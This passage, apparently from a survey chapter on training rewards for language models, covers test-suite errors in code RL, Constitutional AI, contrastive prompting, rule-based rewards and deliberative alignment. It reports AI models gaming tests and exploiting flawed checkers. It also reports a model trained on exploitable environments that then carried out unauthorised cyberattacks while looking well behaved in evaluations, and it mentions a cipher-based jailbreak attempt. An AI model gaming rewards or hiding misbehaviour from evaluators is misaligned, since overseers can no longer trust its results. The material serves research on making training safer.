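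If invalid tests were spread evenly, a suite of 40 would contain four. A correct program that failed just one of these would get no reward under an all-or-nothing scheme, so Zhang and colleagues give partial credit. Their printed formula assigns 1.1 when the number of passed tests is 1, −0.1 when it is 0, and otherwise a tenth of the share passed. Taken literally, the formula would give 1.1 for passing a single test and only 0.1 for passing all 40. The first case almost certainly means that the share passed is 1. On that reading, a program gets 1.1 for passing every test and 0.0975 for passing 39 of 40.

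The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with about 40 tests per problem and measured the share of LiveCodeBench problems it solved.

| Tests used in training | All-or-nothing reward | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 65.41% | 66.30% |
| New tests, without validators | 66.02% | 67.21% |
| New tests, with validators | 67.84% | 68.39% |

Most of the three-point gain comes from the tests. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the new tests without validators add only 0.6 points over the original ones, so writing harder tests achieves little without also removing the invalid ones. Just choosing a varied subset of the original tests raised the score to 66.91%. Partial credit helps most when the validators are absent, as one would expect if it reduces the effect of false fails. The paper gives one score per setting, and differences of half a point could easily be due to chance.

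The size of the partial credit hardly mattered between 0.05 and 0.20, although removing it lowered the scores. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), probably explains this. The policy writes several programs for a problem, and the update depends on the difference between each program's reward and the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. When no program passes every test, this division turns even small differences in partial credit into an update of normal size.

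### The price of stricter tests

A program has to pass every test, so adding a test can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. A larger suite therefore accepts fewer incorrect programs, but usually fewer correct ones too. If each test independently has a 0.1% chance of rejecting a correct program, a suite of 100 tests accepts about 90% of correct programs. At 1% per test, it accepts only about 37%.

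In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests pass wrong programs and fail right ones, using contest programs that people had written and the original dataset had labelled right or wrong. On one problem, extra tests cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also cut the share of right programs that passed from 100% (154 programs) to 80.52% (124). The share started at 100% because the researchers had already discarded any program labelled right that failed the original tests.

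Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the policy. The next table applies the two sets of error rates to pairs, assuming that the rates also hold for the policy's programs and that all 30 newly refused programs are correct.

| Share of the policy's programs that are right | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly ordered pairs, original tests | 68% | 83% | 98% |
| Correctly ordered pairs, with extra tests | 85% | 80% | 35% |

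The stricter suite gives better pairs when fewer than about 47% of the programs are correct. When 90% are correct, most of the programs it rejects are correct, and nearly two thirds of the pairs contain two correct programs. A developer who tightens the tests for a weak policy may therefore need to revisit them as the policy improves.

The assumption about the 30 programs is pessimistic. Manual inspection suggested that the problem has many subtleties the original tests didn't cover, so some of the rejected programs probably contain real bugs. Over 257 problems, the extra tests cut the average pass rate from 8.27% to 2.11% for incorrect programs and from 99.99% to 89.98% for correct ones. The second drop had several causes. On one problem, only three supposedly correct programs failed, and all three had bugs. On another, the inputs were so large that most correct programs ran out of time,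 and only 12% passed. On a third, an input broke the rules of the problem, and fewer than half passed.

Chambon and colleagues limited how many correct programs the tests could reject. They removed tests on which more than 20% of the correct programs timed out or more than 40% failed, up to a maximum number of tests per problem. They then dropped any problem whose remaining tests still rejected more than a quarter of the correct programs or passed more than 5% of the incorrect ones. The problem with the 80.52% stayed in. A stricter limit would have removed it, along with other hard problems whose original tests most needed improving.

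### Why training finds what tests miss

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded programs more likely, whether or not they are right. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that repeated rewards are enough for this to cause trouble, even if the policy never sees the checker's code. When a wrong program passes the checker, the policy produces more programs like it, and those that also pass are rewarded in turn. The same pressure causes overoptimization of a reward model's score.

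Random errors create much less of this pressure. In the worked example, a wrong program earns an average reward of 0.15 and a right one earns 0.95, so the gap between them is 0.80 instead of 1. With P for the rate of false passes and F for the rate of false fails, the gap is

J = 1 − P − F.

If errors are random, correct programs still receive higher rewards on average as long as J, their pass rate minus that of incorrect programs, is above zero. Learning is then slower but still goes in the right direction. One model in Gupta and Joshi's survey scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. Other models tolerated far fewer reversed rewards. The type of error also matters, even at the same J. In a code-generation experiment, a model scored 20.8 without errors. At J = 0.3, it scored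 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes.

Errors that the policy can reproduce are much more dangerous. In work the survey covers, Egashira and colleagues planted a flaw in a checker for arithmetic tasks so that it accepted any answer containing a particular word. The model trained with this checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was sound. Exploiting a flaw that many tasks share earns a reward on all of them, whereas a right answer earns a reward on only one. When a planted flaw worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it.

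The gaps in ordinary test suites may be harder to exploit, because each task has its own. Zhang tested this by training the same small model twice on 250 MBPP tasks, once with the original tests as the reward and once with the extra tests. Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, within the margin of error. False passes didn't become more common during training, and most of the wrong outputs that the tests rewarded already appeared in samples from the untrained model. Training seems to have selected existing mistakes without teaching the model to find gaps.

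This is reassuring only for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps. Even there, in about one in eight groups that contained a passing program, all the positive reward went to programs that failed the extra tests.

### When models game the tests

Some models have learned to satisfy the tests without solving the task, and demonstration data can pass this behaviour on. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 1.2% of the demonstrations contained it, yet two of the six models trained on them began gaming the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

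The effects can extend beyond programming. In work that Zhang cites, Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that a model that learns to game its rewards can then misbehave much more widely. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) followed this up at larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to exploit them, and in simulated tasks it also took seriously harmful actions to get a higher score. These included unauthorised cyberattacks, which the version from before this training never carried out.

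In evaluations without a clear grader, the trained model appeared well behaved, so ordinary safety tests would probably have missed the problem. Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately chose flawed environments to approximate a training run in which developers had made little effort to prevent gaming. It is unclear whether honest mistakes that happen to pass have similar effects. Zhang notes that such mistakes don't involve cheating and that the MBPP experiment didn't test for wider misbehaviour.

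The most direct remedy is to repair the tests before training. Zhang's method, which takes little compute, samples 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would reward false passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the rewarded false passes. They also found that filtering demonstrations by true correctness, not just by test results, stopped models from learning from them to game the tests.

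Consulting a trusted checker during training has limited benefit. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, preventing collapse required a trusted verdict on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing answers that exploited the flaw. Most remedies have little evidence to support them. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false passes during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

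Qi, Wright and colleagues recommend monitoring models during training and attacking the training environments to find flaws. Because these measures won't catch all gaming, they also recommend inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly permits the shortcut so that the model is less likely to associate it with misbehaviour in general. In a 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that it was fixing or removing environments that reward bad behaviour and expanding its alignment training. It added that gaming becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

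### Qualities that tests don't measure

Even a test suite that never passes an incorrect program checks only the properties someone wrote tests for. If two programs produce the same output, tests that compare outputs give them the same verdict, even if one is unreadable or writes users' passwords to a public log. A developer who wants readable, secure or maintainable code has to add a separate check, such as a security scanner or a model judge that scores style.

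Tests that check only correctness can pass slow programs. After reinforcement learning on correctness alone, CWM, a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta, solved 69.8% of the test problems in Chambon and colleagues' study, but only 13.7% of its programs were both correct and as fast as the fastest 30% of human solutions. Adding speed to the reward raised that figure to 30.9% with about the same overall correctness. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, though, the share solved on the first attempt fell from 29.8% to about 26%.

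When the reward included speed, the models also began to leave out class wrappers and other interface structure. This structure makes a program slightly slower, but other software may need it to call the program. The training setup accepted programs without it, so removing it could only increase the reward. Chambon and colleagues suggest adding constraints that preserve the interface or training the models more on following instructions.

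A user's intent is harder to encode, because the request may not make it clear. Liu and colleagues found that task descriptions often don't state which inputs are allowed or how a function should handle exceptions. A program can then follow one reasonable reading and fail tests written for another. The researchers added explicit conditions, such as requiring a number to be positive, to exclude inputs that a task wasn't meant to cover. These conditions make the tests fairer, but someone still has to decide what the task was meant to cover.

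## Constitutional AI and labels from written principles

A test suite can't check whether an answer is cruel or helps someone commit a crime, but developers can write down what they want from an answer and have a model apply those principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) describes how Anthropic used this approach to train an assistant without any human labels for harmfulness. The paper calls the list of principles a constitution. The first stage of the method produces demonstrations, and the second produces preference pairs.

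### Critique and revision

The first stage starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it usually complies with harmful requests. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave practical tips.

The researchers then drew one of 16 principles at random. Each consists of a request for a critique and a matching request for a revision. Some cover harmful, unethical or illegal content in general, while others cover one concern, such as gender bias or whether the answer suits young children. The model criticised its answer and rewrote it. The researchers repeated this process on each revised answer with a newly drawn principle, for four rounds in all.

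In the grocery example, the first critique was that the answer gave advice on committing a crime. The first revision advised against stealing and suggested food banks and assistance programmes. The second critique described this answer as perfect, and the revision barely changed it. The third critique was that the answer should state that theft is illegal, although it already did. The fourth was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, so the last revision left it out.

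Bai and colleagues found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made small changes. Critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Sometimes the model wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompt.

The researchers ran this process on 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of them while trying to provoke harmful answers, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335 from examples. Each prompt had four revised answers, for a total of about 731,000. The researchers then trained a pretrained model to imitate these revisions. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained it on two answers from the helpful model for each of 135,296 ordinary prompts written by people.

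The trained model is the starting policy for the second stage. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the policy sometimes gives, so it works faster if the policy already tends to decline harmful requests.

### Comparing two answers under a principle

In the second stage, a model replaces the human labeller. The policy answers each harmful prompt twice. For the grocery question, answer A might be a bare refusal, while answer B might advise against stealing and mention food banks. A feedback model, usually a pretrained model without further training, receives the conversation, one principle and both answers. As in the PaLM 2 experiments, the label consists of the probabilities the model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next word.

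This stage has its own 16 principles, and the researchers again drew one at random for each comparison. One is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Another is to choose the less harmful answer but avoid preachy ones. Under the first of these, the feedback model might prefer answer B with probability 0.7.

One comparison per prompt gave 182,831 pairs labelled for harmlessness. The researchers combined them with 135,296 pairs that people had labelled for helpfulness, and trained a single reward model, which they call a preference model, on the mixture. This model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The initial policy had also generated the answers in the harmlessness pairs, so the reward model had learned from answers much like those it scored, at least early in training.

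Only the harmlessness labels were automatic. People labelled all the helpfulness pairs, which make up 43% of the reward model's data, and the model that wrote the critiques and revisions was also trained on human helpfulness labels. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples and almost a quarter of the harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues expected that developers could eventually do without human helpfulness labels too, but they didn't test this.

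### Soft and clamped labels

The feedback model's probability of 0.7 can serve as the label itself, which is called a soft label. A hard label rounds it to 1. Let p be the label and Δ the difference between the two answers' scores. The soft-label loss, the same as for the PaLM 2 judge's probabilities, has the derivative σ(Δ) − p with respect to Δ, so it is lowest where σ(Δ) = p. Solving for Δ gives the best-fitting score gap:

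Δ = log( p / (1 − p) ).

This gap determines how strongly the reward changes the policy. Under the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty, a gap of Δ multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by exp(Δ/β). The table uses β = 0.1 as an example. Real training stops far short of the largest values, but they show the direction in which the reward shifts the policy.

| Label p | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
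|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting score gap | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.6 |
| Factor applied to the odds, β = 0.1 | 58 | 1 million | 10²⁰ |

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones when the feedback model answered directly. They think this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning verdicts given a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

In a second version of the method, the helpful model wrote out its reasoning step by step before choosing, which made its probabilities poorly calibrated. The reasoning usually stated which answer was better, so the probability that followed simply reflected that decision and was close to 0 or 1. A label of 0.99 trains the preference model to score the two answers 4.6 apart, even if they are almost equally good.

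The researchers therefore clamped these labels to between 40% and 60%, raising any lower probability to 40% and reducing any higher one to 60%. This limited the target score gap for any pair to 0.41. Clamping to 20–80% improved the results slightly, and 40–60% improved them further. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

Clamping preserves which response the model preferred but discards most of the information about how confident it was. Sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging their verdicts would measure the model's uncertainty better, but would take several times as much compute. The problem is still relevant because developers now more commonly have the model explain its reasoning before it selects an answer, according to Lambert in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training.

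Soft labels can also make DPO worse. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared three versions of DPO on everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film. A PaLM 2 model supplied the labels and also judged the trained policies' plans against GPT-4's. Ordinary DPO with hard labels won 66% of the comparisons, but DPO with the soft-label loss won only 36%. A third version, which multiplies the gap between the two log-ratios by 2p − 1, won 72%.

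When p is 0.5, the third version ignores the pair, while the soft-label loss still pushes the gap towards zero. The soft-label loss predicted PaLM 2's labels best of the three but produced the worst plans, so a good fit to the labels doesn't guarantee good answers.

### How crowdworkers rated the models

Before training anything, Bai and colleagues checked whether models could recognise the better of two answers. Models got more than 90% right on an existing set of 221 pairs, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Larger models did better, and step-by-step reasoning helped them significantly. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

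Crowdworkers then tested the trained policies by holding conversations in which two models answered at every turn and choosing the better answer. Their 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness covered 24 versions of the models. The researchers converted the results to Elo scores, the ratings used in chess.

| Training | Source of harmlessness data | Rank for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
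| Both constitutional stages | revisions and AI labels | 1 |
| Human feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness | human labels | 2 |
| Critique and revision only | revisions | 3 |
| Human feedback on helpfulness only | none | 4 |

The model trained only on revisions was less helpful than both human-feedback models. The second stage made the policy much more harmless without making it much less helpful. At any given level of helpfulness, the policies trained with AI labels were less harmful than those trained with human labels. The version with written reasoning was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one without.

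### The changed rule on evasive answers

The comparison with human labels is not entirely fair, because the crowdworkers who provided Anthropic's harmlessness labels judged only which answer was more harmful. An answer such as "I can't answer that" does no harm, so they often preferred it. The model trained on these labels refused even to discuss the best career path for a woman, while the constitutional model recommended following one's interests and skills.

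For the 2022 tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human-feedback model had learned from labels made under the old rule, but crowdworkers graded it under the new one. Anthropic designed the constitutional method to avoid evasive answers from the start.

The human-feedback model's harmlessness score fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it had grown more evasive. A second measurement, which had no rule about evasion, supports this explanation. They trained a language model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. By this measure, the human-feedback model became less harmful as training went on.

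The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model labels harm better than people do. To test that, people would have to relabel the same pairs under the new rule. The results are better evidence that written principles make the aim of training easy to change. Anthropic could rewrite a few sentences and run the labelling again, whereas new human labels would have required tens of thousands of fresh comparisons.

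### The effect of critiques and the number of principles

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with reward models trained on human labels to find out which parts of the first stage mattered. Harmlessness rose with each of the four revisions, while helpfulness fell. They warn that such scores are less reliable when they are high, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

The researchers also tried asking for a revision without a critique. This made small models' revisions worse but made almost no difference for large models. They kept the critiques because these might make the model's reasoning more visible. But when the model asks for something the answer already contains, as in the grocery example, its critique is a poor explanation of why it changed the answer.

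Using more principles didn't make the revisions more harmless. Bai and colleagues expected a longer list to produce more varied answers, which would help reinforcement learning, but didn't measure this. In the second stage, drawing from 16 principles made the reward model noticeably more robust than using a single principle for every label.

*C3AI* (2025) tested the effect of the number of principles on Llama 3 8B. One model was trained on labels based on Anthropic's full constitution, which had grown to 58 principles, and another on labels based on 15 that a statistical method had selected. Both had win rates above 55% on principles that discourage unwanted behaviour, so removing three quarters of the list didn't eliminate the benefit there.

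### Harsh answers and stock phrases

After too much reinforcement learning, the constitutional models became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions. They also added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to these questions. This is a case of overoptimization. The phrases presumably raised the reward model's score whether or not they suited the question.

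Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or condescending answers, which seemed to help. Drawing from many principles and using soft or clamped labels also seemed to help. They judged the principles by reading samples and reported no measurements, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Replications on small open models

Anthropic's main results came from models with 52 billion parameters. Smaller models are worse at critiquing and judging responses, so several groups have tested whether the method still works on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

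Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) used Mistral 7B to criticise and revise its own answers to about 42,600 prompts from Anthropic's public data. Half of the results became demonstrations and half preference pairs, with the revision as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. This method assumes that the revision is always better, instead of comparing the two answers against a principle.

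The assumption sometimes fails. In one variant, where the developers changed the principles to ask for humorous refusals, a revision told the user that night was the better time to steal from a convenience store, then suggested a legal way to make money. Small models also needed worked examples to stop them from opening with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", which the policy would otherwise have learned to imitate.

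The trained model still avoided undesirable content on all ten test prompts, compared with five for a baseline trained without the constitutional data. When the prompt told the model to play a character without rules, the trained model avoided such content on five prompts and the baseline on one. Hugging Face found no clear loss of helpfulness. But a version trained only on the demonstrations had the same safety results, so this small test gives no evidence that the preference pairs improved safety.

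Xue Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, had less success with Llama 3 8B. The model critiqued and revised its own answers, and GPT-4o compared pairs of its answers under Anthropic's principles. Zhang then trained the model on about 5,000 of these pairs with DPO. The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%, but the average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations graded out of ten, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped by one point.

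In some conversations, the final model also collapsed into repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many revisions contained repeated emojis that the model had learned to imitate. Zhang concludes that self-improvement, like mathematical ability, emerges only in larger models. Hugging Face's success with a model of similar size suggests that the quality of the revisions matters at least as much as model size.

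Zhang later tested this explanation in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. GPT-4o-mini removed repeated sentences and emojis first from the revisions and then from the answer pairs, without changing whether an answer refused or complied. Training on the cleaned data was stable, and by the end the model favoured the chosen answer in 68% of pairs. Zhang had not yet measured safety, helpfulness or repetition on new prompts, and smooth training curves can't show whether the model still repeats itself.

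*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Phan, 2025) tested critique and revision without training. The study used four models, whose tendency to refuse was suppressed by removing one direction from their internal activations, and gave each model 90 harmful prompts. The two models based on Llama wrote much safer revisions. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

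The way the researchers suppressed refusals may explain part of this difference. Their method lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgment from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but hardly affected the Llama models. Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong, yet it could still pick out harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. Such a model might therefore give usable labels in the second stage even though its critiques in the first are poor, but Chacón Menke and Phan didn't test this.

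Many researchers have proposed extensions of the method, but Lambert finds few that are documented as clear improvements. One recent extension moves critique and revision from the training data into the model's answer. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a draft, criticise it under a constitution in the prompt and then revise it. During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward if the revision was better than the draft. A second comparison, with the untrained model's answer, kept the model from deliberately writing bad drafts to earn this reward. The constitution changed from prompt to prompt, so the model had to learn how to apply principles it hadn't seen.

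Bell and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 7B with the 2022 method. On new principles, the same model trained with their own method had a win rate of 77% against the 2022-style model, whether or not the latter had the principles in its prompt. This test favours their method, because the 2022 procedure trains a model on one fixed constitution and was never meant to prepare it for others. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers. In a check, 162 human annotators preferred the new method in 85% of comparisons, while Claude preferred it in 91%.

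In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model was the judge in its own reinforcement learning. The trained model had a win rate of 89% against the original model prompted with the same principles. The rate was 95% with a larger judge and 78% before reinforcement learning. A small model's verdicts can therefore be good enough to improve it. However, GPT-4.1 had written the critiques and revisions for the initial demonstrations, so the model didn't learn the whole process from its own output.

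## Rules, rubrics and longer constitutions

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the feedback model to decide what counts as harm. Later methods give the model more specific guidance or use the written norms at a different step. Developers use the norms to tell a model what to write or to guide its reasoning, or they turn them into yes-or-no questions or into a marking scheme for each prompt.

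### Asking for a good answer and a bad one

In each of Qwen2's safety pairs, one answer was generated under an instruction to follow a principle and the other under an instruction to depart from it, and the labels came from these instructions. Yang and colleagues give no error rate for the labels. *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), by a different group, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), tests the idea more fully.

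The researchers made two copies of each conversation. Just before the assistant's reply, they added a short description in parentheses, which asked for a harmless response in one copy and a harmful one in the other. A pretrained LLaMA model continued both copies, and the answer from the "harmless" copy was automatically labeled as preferred. The researchers trained a preference model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning on LLaMA 7B. They applied the method to harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, with about 40,000 prompts for each.

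The two prompts should be worded as similarly as possible, because any unintended difference, such as a more formal tone, can carry over into the answers and then into the preference model.

Contrasting prompts produce answers that are easier to tell apart. In one conversation, a user wanted to make a damaging claim about someone. Both answers to the ordinary prompt helped the user, yet a LLaMA 7B judge preferred one with a probability of 0.58, a stronger preference than it showed in most other comparisons. With the contrasting prompts, one answer warned about the consequences and the other encouraged the user.

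The accuracy of these labels depends on how often the model follows its instructions. Suppose the model writes a harmless answer 90% of the time when told to, and a harmful one 70% of the time when told to. If the two answers are independent, 63% of pairs have the right order, 27% contain two harmless answers, 7% contain two harmful ones and 3% are reversed. A model with safety training may refuse to write harmful answers. If it complies only 20% of the time, 18% of pairs have the right order, 8% are reversed and 72% contain two harmless answers. The labels on that 72% don't reflect any difference in harm.

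A judge can catch such errors by labeling the finished pairs without knowing which prompt produced which answer. Yang, Klein and colleagues trained policies on both kinds of label, and the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the automatic labels.

| | LLaMA 7B writes and judges the pairs | LLaMA 30B writes and judges the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
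| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

The smaller model was much better at writing contrasting answers than at judging them. With the larger model, judging worked about as well as writing contrasting answers for harmlessness and helpfulness, and better for outlines. Current judges are far stronger than LLaMA 30B, so a developer today would probably do better to have a judge check the pairs than to assume the instructions produced the intended contrast.

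The comparison with ordinary AI feedback follows a similar pattern. On a scale where 4.5 means no preference, human raters gave the contrast-trained policy 5.62 for harmlessness and 5.88 for helpfulness when the 7B model supplied the data, and 4.71 and 4.51 when the 30B model did. The AI judge had no worked examples, which Bai and colleagues had found important for harmlessness, so the 7B result partly reflects a weak baseline.

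The preference models were also less accurate than the policies' results suggest. On 2,000 pairs with human labels, the model trained on the 7B contrast pairs matched the human harmlessness labels only 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. The model trained on the 7B judge's labels matched them 35.6% of the time. Training on pairs with an obvious difference may be enough to move a policy in the right general direction, but not enough for a preference model to classify close cases correctly.

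*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) adds a way to check generated pairs without a separate judge. The method scores both answers by comparing how probable each one is under the two contrasting prompts used to generate the pair. If an answer is equally probable under both, the instruction probably had little effect on it.

### Splitting a policy into yes-or-no questions

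OpenAI's rule-based rewards address a different weakness: broad principles don't specify how to refuse. When annotators ranked answers about self-harm for one OpenAI experiment, some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. Correcting this preference means relabelling the data. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) instead broke the desired behaviour into small parts and wrote each one down.

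Their method starts with a policy that assigns one of three types of response to each kind of request. The model should briefly refuse requests for criminal advice, refuse requests for self-harm methods with an empathetic apology, and comply with safe requests, including ones that only mention harmful material. The researchers then broke each type of response into propositions that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user".

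A language model grades each answer by reading it with the prompt and giving a probability that each proposition is true. Rules then combine the propositions into classes. In a simplified example, an ideal refusal apologises, declines and doesn't judge the user. A refusal that criticises the user is less good, and an answer that complies is unacceptable.

To tune the grader's prompts, the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand. The largest grader, about the size of GPT-4, classified 93.6% of the propositions correctly, compared with 74.8% for the next largest and 43.8% for the smallest. Even a simple question, such as whether a text contains an apology, therefore needs a capable grader.

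The total reward for an answer is

R = R₀ + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

where R₀ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a probability from the grader, and each w is a weight. The researchers learned the weights from ranked answers. For a better answer and a worse one, the loss is

max( 0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better) ),

which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives an accusatory refusal 2.0 and a polite one 1.5, so the loss is 1.5. If the grader's probabilities for "judgmental" are 0.9 and 0.1, a weight of −2 changes the totals to 0.2 and 1.3. The polite refusal now leads by 1.1, and the loss is zero. With only about 20 weights per response type, fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop.

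The ranked answers came from contrasting instructions, as in RLCD. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four answers. If the prompt called for a refusal, it wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer that complied. Unlike in RLCD, the grader and other filters then tested whether each answer had the intended traits, and the model tried again when an answer failed. The ideal answers also served as demonstrations.

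Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model. For the first two columns below, members of the research team judged answers without knowing which model wrote them. F1 is the harmonic mean of those two columns. The last column shows an automatic grader's verdicts on 790 unsafe prompts from real users.

| Safety data | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 | Safe answers to unsafe prompts |
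|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance between safety and usefulness, as measured by F1, but human labels gave the safest model. On the unsafe prompts from real users, the rule-trained model produced disallowed content in about 4% of its answers, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels. F1 weights safety and usefulness equally, which a developer worried about dangerous requests might not accept.

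The human data also contained too few examples of refusals ranked low, so in a first run the model trained on it refused every safe request in the test. The researchers repaired the data before the comparison in the table. The remaining difference may reflect which responses the annotators compared, as well as how well they judged them.

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4. It describes them as harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and suggests combining them with human feedback for those tasks.

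Another problem with a long list of rules is that many won't apply to a given prompt. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of a rule about animal protection and a conversation about cybercrime. When the researchers asked Llama 3 70B whether an answer followed an irrelevant rule, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were both low. They therefore scored each rule by the probability of "yes" minus that of "no". For example, an irrelevant rule with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04 would score 0.01, while a broken rule with 0.03 and 0.92 would score −0.89, even though their "yes" probabilities are almost the same.

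### Reasoning from the text of a policy

Rule-based rewards and the 2022 constitutional method train a model without giving it the policy text, so it has to infer the policy from scores and labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that trains the model on the text directly. The company used this method for its o-series reasoning models.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each prompt in a safety category, the developers put the relevant part of the policy in the model's instructions, and the model reasons about it before answering. A judge that is also given the policy scores the results, and the developers discard those with low scores. They then remove the policy from the instructions and train the model on the prompt, reasoning and answer, so the model has to learn to recall the policy.

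In the final reinforcement learning stage, the same judge supplies the reward and still has access to the written policy. People write the policy but label none of the answers. The method produces filtered demonstrations and rewards, but the judge's scores could equally well be used to rank several answers and form preference pairs.

In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request with a simple letter-substitution cipher. The user wants a payment method that the police can't trace, for use on a pornographic website, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls that the policy forbids helping people evade the law, and refuses.

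OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from these models in other ways besides its safety training, such as its ability to reason at length before answering. The comparison shows that the whole system worked well, but it is weaker evidence of how much the policy text contributed.

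In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) gave a safety policy to open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and had these teachers write reasoning and answers. They then trained student models on the responses that passed a safety classifier. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but didn't always produce safer students. Weak teachers could also harm a student's general ability, and one 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

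The student models had learned to reason about safety but still sometimes gave unsafe answers. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. A student's internal state was also closer to that of the untrained student when it gave an unsafe answer, which suggests that the old behaviour remained after training.

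The researchers used this as a score for best-of-n, keeping whichever of the eight answers was least similar to the old model. This reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. It also lowered scores by 7.6% on grade-school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, so distance from the old model is a rough measure of safety, and selecting for it sometimes discards good answers.

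OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public description of how it intends its models to behave, calls deliberative alignment helpful but "not a complete solution". A model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

### A rubric for each prompt

One policy can cover thousands of requests for criminal advice, but no single list of criteria suits both a physics question and a request for help with a museum exhibit. Developers therefore have a language model write a rubric for each prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a user who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of its ten criteria are strict, such as including exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, while others are matters of degree, such as using engaging language.

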